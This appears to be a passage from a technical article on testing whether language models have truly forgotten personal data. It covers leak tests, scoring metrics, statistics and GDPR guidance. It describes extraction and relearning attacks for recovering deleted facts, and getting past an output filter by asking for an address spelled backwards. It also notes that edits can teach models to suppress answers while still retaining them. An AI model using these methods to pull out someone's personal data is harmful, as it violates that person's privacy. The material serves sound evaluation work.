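| Facts left after removing shared ones | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions written | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Share of all facts found that MUSE's own questions touch | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy of the extracted facts, checked by hand | 76% | 61% |

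The last row is a reason not to take "every fact" literally. In a sample of passages, about a quarter of the triples from news and two-fifths of those from books misrepresented the text, and the check didn't count facts the software had missed.

LUCID's advantage over MUSE is that it shows which facts survive an edit, which testers need to know if they must answer to individual people. Jiang and colleagues emphasize how many more leaks they found. On the news articles, the original model gave 4,688 fully matching answers to LUCID's questions and 33 to MUSE's 100. But LUCID asked about 700 times as many questions, and its leak rate was lower, at 6.7 percent against 33 percent.

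Removing the shared facts also reduced the share of questions that counted as leaks from the four unlearned news models, from a range of 10.5 to 14.4 percent to a range of 5.3 to 7.0 percent. Many of the apparent leaks were facts that the models were supposed to keep. If a newspaper that stays in the training data also prints Northgate Clinic's opening hours, a model that gives those hours doesn't show that the edit failed. LUCID removes only exact duplicates, though, so a shared fact can remain in the test if the two texts word it differently.

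To test whether one person's information has been removed, the tester can build a graph of what the model knows about that person before unlearning, as Shah and colleagues do. Building the graph took them between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model per person, but the tester can reuse it for any number of edits.

### Separate prompts for editing and testing

The people who make the edit shouldn't see the test prompts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) goes further, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the training set and Gemini 3 Pro to write the test set, so that a method can't succeed merely by learning one model's style. Each question appears as ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. The test includes direct, indirect and reversed questions. A reversed question gives the answer and asks for the subject, such as "Who works at Northgate Clinic?" for Velden.

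In that study, a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the versions reveals it. This rule is sensible for privacy because an attacker needs only one success, but it also gives a model more chances to guess correctly by luck. If a model that never learned the answer would guess it 3 percent of the time on each of 15 wordings, independently, it would guess right at least once for 37 percent of the facts. Testers therefore have to score the reference model by the same rule.

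### Running the tests

| Test | What the tester does | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Samples many replies to the prompt used for the edit | Reference model, same number of replies |
| Reworded | Uses new wordings, other languages and added context | Reference model, same prompts |
| Multi-hop | Asks questions that depend on the deleted fact | The same kind of question about someone whose facts were kept |
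| Extraction | Collects a fixed number of guesses from prompts and hidden states | Reference model, same number of guesses |
| Relearning | Trains a copy on other people's facts, then asks | Reference model, same training |

The relearning test comes last and uses a copy of the model because it changes the weights. The other tests should also cover any version with rounded weights that the company plans to release.

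*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests the stored memories of AI agents, not edited weights, but two of its precautions apply here. It runs a control version of each case alongside the version with the request to forget, which shows whether the system could give the fact in the first place. It also asks every question in a fresh session and saves none of the answers, so a fact leaked in one answer isn't available for the next question.

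### How much is guessing?

Suppose the tester attacks 100 deleted facts and recovers 12 from the edited model and 10 from the reference model. With $p_E$ and $p_R$ for the two recovery rates and $n$ for the number of facts, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

$$(p_E-p_R)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{n}+\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n}}$$

This gives 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. The edited model might leak 11 points more than the reference or 7 points less. The result is compatible with complete removal, but it doesn't establish it. If the company had claimed an excess of no more than 5 points, this test would be too small to support the claim. Reliably detecting a true difference between 12 and 10 percent would take about 3,800 facts for each model. (The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both models get the same questions, comparing them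 question by question usually gives a narrower interval.)

If the reference model instead gives none of the 100 answers, the formula isn't reliable, but a method that handles zero counts puts the difference at 6 to 20 points. If the two models were equally likely to give the answers, all 12 recoveries would come from the edited model in only about 1 in 6,000 tests. So the 12 recoveries are strong evidence of retention here, although they were weak evidence in the first case.

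The total can also hide the important cases. Suppose 50 of the facts are countries of birth and 50 are phone numbers. Both models recover ten countries, and the edited model also recovers two phone numbers, so the totals are again 12 and 10. A country is often easy to guess from a name, but a phone number with seven unknown digits has ten million possibilities. The two correct phone numbers are therefore nearly conclusive on their own, even though the totals are close. Easy and hard answers need separate results.

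Most companies can't afford to retrain a large model as a reference, but they can use matched fictional people as a cheaper control. The tester invents 50 people with Mara Velden's profession and town and names of similar origin, then asks the edited model where each of them works. If the model names Northgate Clinic for 4 percent of them and in 4 percent of its replies about Velden, her name doesn't seem to affect the answer. If the rate for her is 20 percent instead, the association has probably survived. If the model names the clinic for the others but never for her, it has learned from the edit to avoid the answer.

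This control has two weaknesses. First, the edit may have changed the model's replies about people with similar names, so the tester should ask the original model the same questions. Second, invented people don't appear in the training data, whereas the model may legitimately retain the fact that Velden shares an office with Jonas Reik. A reference model would include that clue.

### Scoring the replies

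An *exact match* test counts a reply as a leak only if it contains the stored answer character for character. This suits an e-mail address, but it misses a phone number with different spacing, or "the Northgate practice" when the stored answer is "Northgate Clinic". The tester can reduce such errors by standardizing formats and listing accepted variants before the test.

*Text overlap*, often measured with a score called ROUGE, has the opposite fault. Suppose the stored answer is "Mara Velden works at Northgate Clinic in Corbury". The false reply "Mara Velden works at Harbour School in Corbury" contains six of the stored answer's eight words and scores 0.75, while the reply "Northgate" reveals the secret but scores only 0.125.

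A language model can judge meaning better than word matching can, but the choice of judge can change the result more than the edit does. Jiang and colleagues counted 4,688 leaks from the original news model when they required a reply to contain every word of the answer, and 23,605 when they used a second model to judge whether the reply and the answer meant the same thing. No unlearning method in their news experiment changed either count by more than about a fifth.

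Judges also make mistakes on easy cases. In *Confess What You Know*, comparing a list of facts with itself gave an agreement score of 0.983 instead of 1. An error rate of 2 percent sounds harmless, but if a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of clean replies and a fact fails after any one of 15 replies is flagged, about 26 percent of fully removed facts will fail. People should check a sample of the judgments, including every reported leak if there are few. Once the error rates are known, a standard correction from medical testing gives a better estimate of the leak rate:

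$$\text{true rate}\approx\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Here $r$ is the share of replies that the judge flags, $f$ is the share of clean replies it flags by mistake, and $t$ is the share of real leaks it catches. With $r = 0.12$, $f = 0.02$ and $t = 0.90$, the estimate is 11.4 percent.

A removal test should count leaks, wrong answers, refusals and gibberish separately. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trains models to reply "forgot" when the prompt tells them to forget something. Its forgetting score is the share of cases in which they do, and any other reply counts as a hallucination. A model that still knew where Velden works would therefore pass if it had learned to say "forgot", while a wrong guess from a model that had never known would count as a failure. If the edited model refuses 90 percent of the time and the reference model 5 percent, a low leak rate probably reflects suppression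 rather than removal.

### Testing the metrics

Researchers can test a metric on models they already know hold or lack the facts, and a metric can fail that test. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small Llama models on 400 TOFU questions or on the same facts in other forms, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They measured how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups using a *faithfulness* score, which is the probability that a model with the facts scores higher on the metric than one without them. A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than chance.

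They also checked whether a metric's verdict survived changes to the model, using roughly 400 unlearned models and keeping those that the metric had passed and that remained usable. For relearning, they trained both the unlearned model and the reference model on the deleted facts and computed

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right)$$

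If the reference model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $R$ is 0.5. This training reteaches the answers, so the unlearned model's rise is informative only when compared with the reference model's. A second score falls below 1 when rounding the weights to 4 bits makes the deleted facts more visible. The last column combines all three using harmonic means, so a single low score pulls the result down.

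| Metric | Faithfulness | After rounding | After relearning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

*Extraction strength* measures how little of the answer a model must be given to complete the rest. *Exact memorization* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the tokens before them. *Min-K* uses a text's least probable tokens to estimate whether the text was in the training data.

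The ranking may not carry over to other data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) made a similar comparison of 13 metrics on a model that reads images, and the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE-L came first and second. Min-K separated the TOFU models well but failed on the Enron e-mails, where Chen and colleagues found that it scored 0.436 for the original model and 0.424 for an unlearned one, both worse than chance and almost the same. They left it out of their benchmark because knowing that an e-mail was in the training data is different from extracting the phone number in it. A tester should check a metric on planted facts of the same kind as the deleted ones before relying on it.

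Combining metrics doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first among eight unlearning methods, partly because its forgetting score of 0.32 was close to the reference model's 0.31. But in the *Cascade* experiments, a SimNPO model gave about half as many exact answers as the original model. The two studies may have used different settings, but a good average score is no substitute for trying to extract the facts.

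### Do forgetting scores generalize?

Most metrics are computed only on the text that the developers set out to delete. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of these metrics also hold for new sentences that draw on the same material. They trained a copy of the original model further on the text to be forgotten, then generated sentences that this training had made more probable. They repeatedly reworded the sentences to move their hidden states away from those of the original text, and kept only sentences that were still fluent and related. About 100 of them were enough for a test.

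They compared seven metrics on the deleted text and on these *surrogate* sentences, for three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods. They counted two average scores as inconsistent if they differed by more than half a standard deviation. That happened in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1 percent), and the surrogates usually looked less forgotten than the deleted text. The scores were inconsistent in 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, 22 of 42 for texts about biological weapons, and 17 of 42 for toxic comments.

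These results show that a good score on the deleted text may be a poor guide to the score on related text. It is less clear how much the models had retained. Jia and colleagues judged it too expensive to train a model without the deleted text, so nobody knows how such a model would have scored on the surrogates. Any model trained on enough fantasy novels might score some of those sentences as familiar. The procedure also searches for sentences on which the metrics are likely to disagree. As Jia and colleagues point out, it can show that a metric is unreliable but cannot show that one is sound.

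They don't recommend surrogates when the aim is to remove exact personal data, because a sentence related to Velden's e-mail address doesn't contain the address. But a new sentence about her morning walk to the clinic could reveal her employer without repeating a word of the staff page, so tests for facts like that should include some text from outside the deleted documents.

### Checking what should remain

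An edit that ruins the model will pass most leak tests, so the tester also has to measure what the model still knows. Maini and colleagues test knowledge increasingly distant from the deleted material, starting with other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world. For Mara Velden, the closest questions would be about her profession and other facts she hasn't asked the company to delete. The next would be about her colleagues and strangers with similar names or addresses, and the last would be ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

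*DUSK* (2025) tests removal when documents share facts. It checks whether a model has lost the facts found only in the deleted documents, kept those that also appear elsewhere, and stopped repeating the deleted wording, even when the fact itself may stay.

### Reporting results fact by fact

A report should list the claim, the model versions, the settings, the number of replies and every attack the tester tried, including those that failed. It should then give results for each fact. In this invented example, each pair of numbers shows how many of 100 replies contained the answer, first for the edited model and then for the reference model.

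| Fact | Original model, best attack | Direct | Reworded | Multi-hop | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, employer | 62 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 6 / 5 |
| Person A, e-mail address | 41 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Person B, phone number | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The employer appears about as often as guessing would predict. The e-mail address has survived, because the edited model gives it after relearning and the reference model never does. The phone number cannot be tested, because no attack recovered it even from the original model. On average, the edited model gave the answer in 4.3 percent of replies after relearning and the reference model in 1.7 percent, but these averages do not describe the result for any of the three details.

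The table uses codes instead of names because printing the names in a public report would reveal whose information the company had tried to hide. The test prompts and the key to the codes need the same protection as the original data.

### What European law asks

None of these procedures is a legal requirement. Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't specify how to test a language model, and its right to erasure has limits. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, describes these limits in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds, for example that the organization no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully, and there are five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims. Where the right applies, the organization has to erase the data "without undue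 delay".

The closest thing to a technical standard is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), though it concerns anonymity rather than removal. The Irish authority had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR wouldn't apply to it. According to the opinion, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's training data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time, available technology and what other information an attacker might have. They should also consider direct access to the model and the possibility that it gets out unintentionally.

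Much of this fits the research. Because the opinion says "any person", an average leak rate isn't enough, and because it covers direct access, attacks on weights and hidden states count too. But it sets no percentage or number of prompts and leaves authorities to assess each case. It doesn't define success by comparison with a reference model, so an edited model that leaks no more than one that never learned the fact isn't automatically anonymous. The opinion also concerns everyone in the training data, so removing Mara Velden's address wouldn't make a model anonymous if it still output Jonas Reik's. A company whose model isn't anonymous may still have to act on her request.

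Later guidance has added little on models. The 2026 report draws on a survey of 764 organizations by 32 authorities. Its recommendations aren't binding, but its chapter on back-ups advises organizations to verify that they have erased the data and to be able to demonstrate it. An organization that can't safely alter a back-up is advised to keep track of erasure requests and apply them if it restores the old system. A company that returns to an earlier version of a model faces the same problem, because the deleted facts return with it. The authorities also found that some organizations only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. It is still unclear whether an edit that only suppresses an answer would fail for the same reason. In February 2026, the EDPB was still working on new guidelines on anonymization.

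### Is any finite test enough?

No finite test can prove removal, because there will always be another prompt or attack to try. Jia and colleagues also raise the possibility that nobody can faithfully evaluate the removal of broad knowledge at all. Test results therefore can't justify the word "removed", but they are still useful. If a report says that 3,000 replies and five kinds of attack failed to produce an address, Velden can estimate roughly how much effort a stranger would need. That claim is misleading only if someone quotes it without the limits of the test. Such testing also lets a company choose between two edits, and it would have caught an edit like GRACE, which failed as soon as the prompt got shorter.

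An output filter can be better than an edit if the company runs the model on its own servers and the secret is an exact string. The filter can block the address the same day without damaging the model's other knowledge. However, it leaves the address in the weights, the company has to keep a copy of what it blocks, and a user may get around it by asking for the address spelled backwards. It also doesn't protect the address in copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

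Retraining without the relevant pages makes more sense when the model is small, when many people have asked for deletion, or when the company plans to replace the model soon. In the last case, the company could filter the address now and leave the pages out of the next training run. The new model would still need testing, in case the developers missed a page that gives the address.
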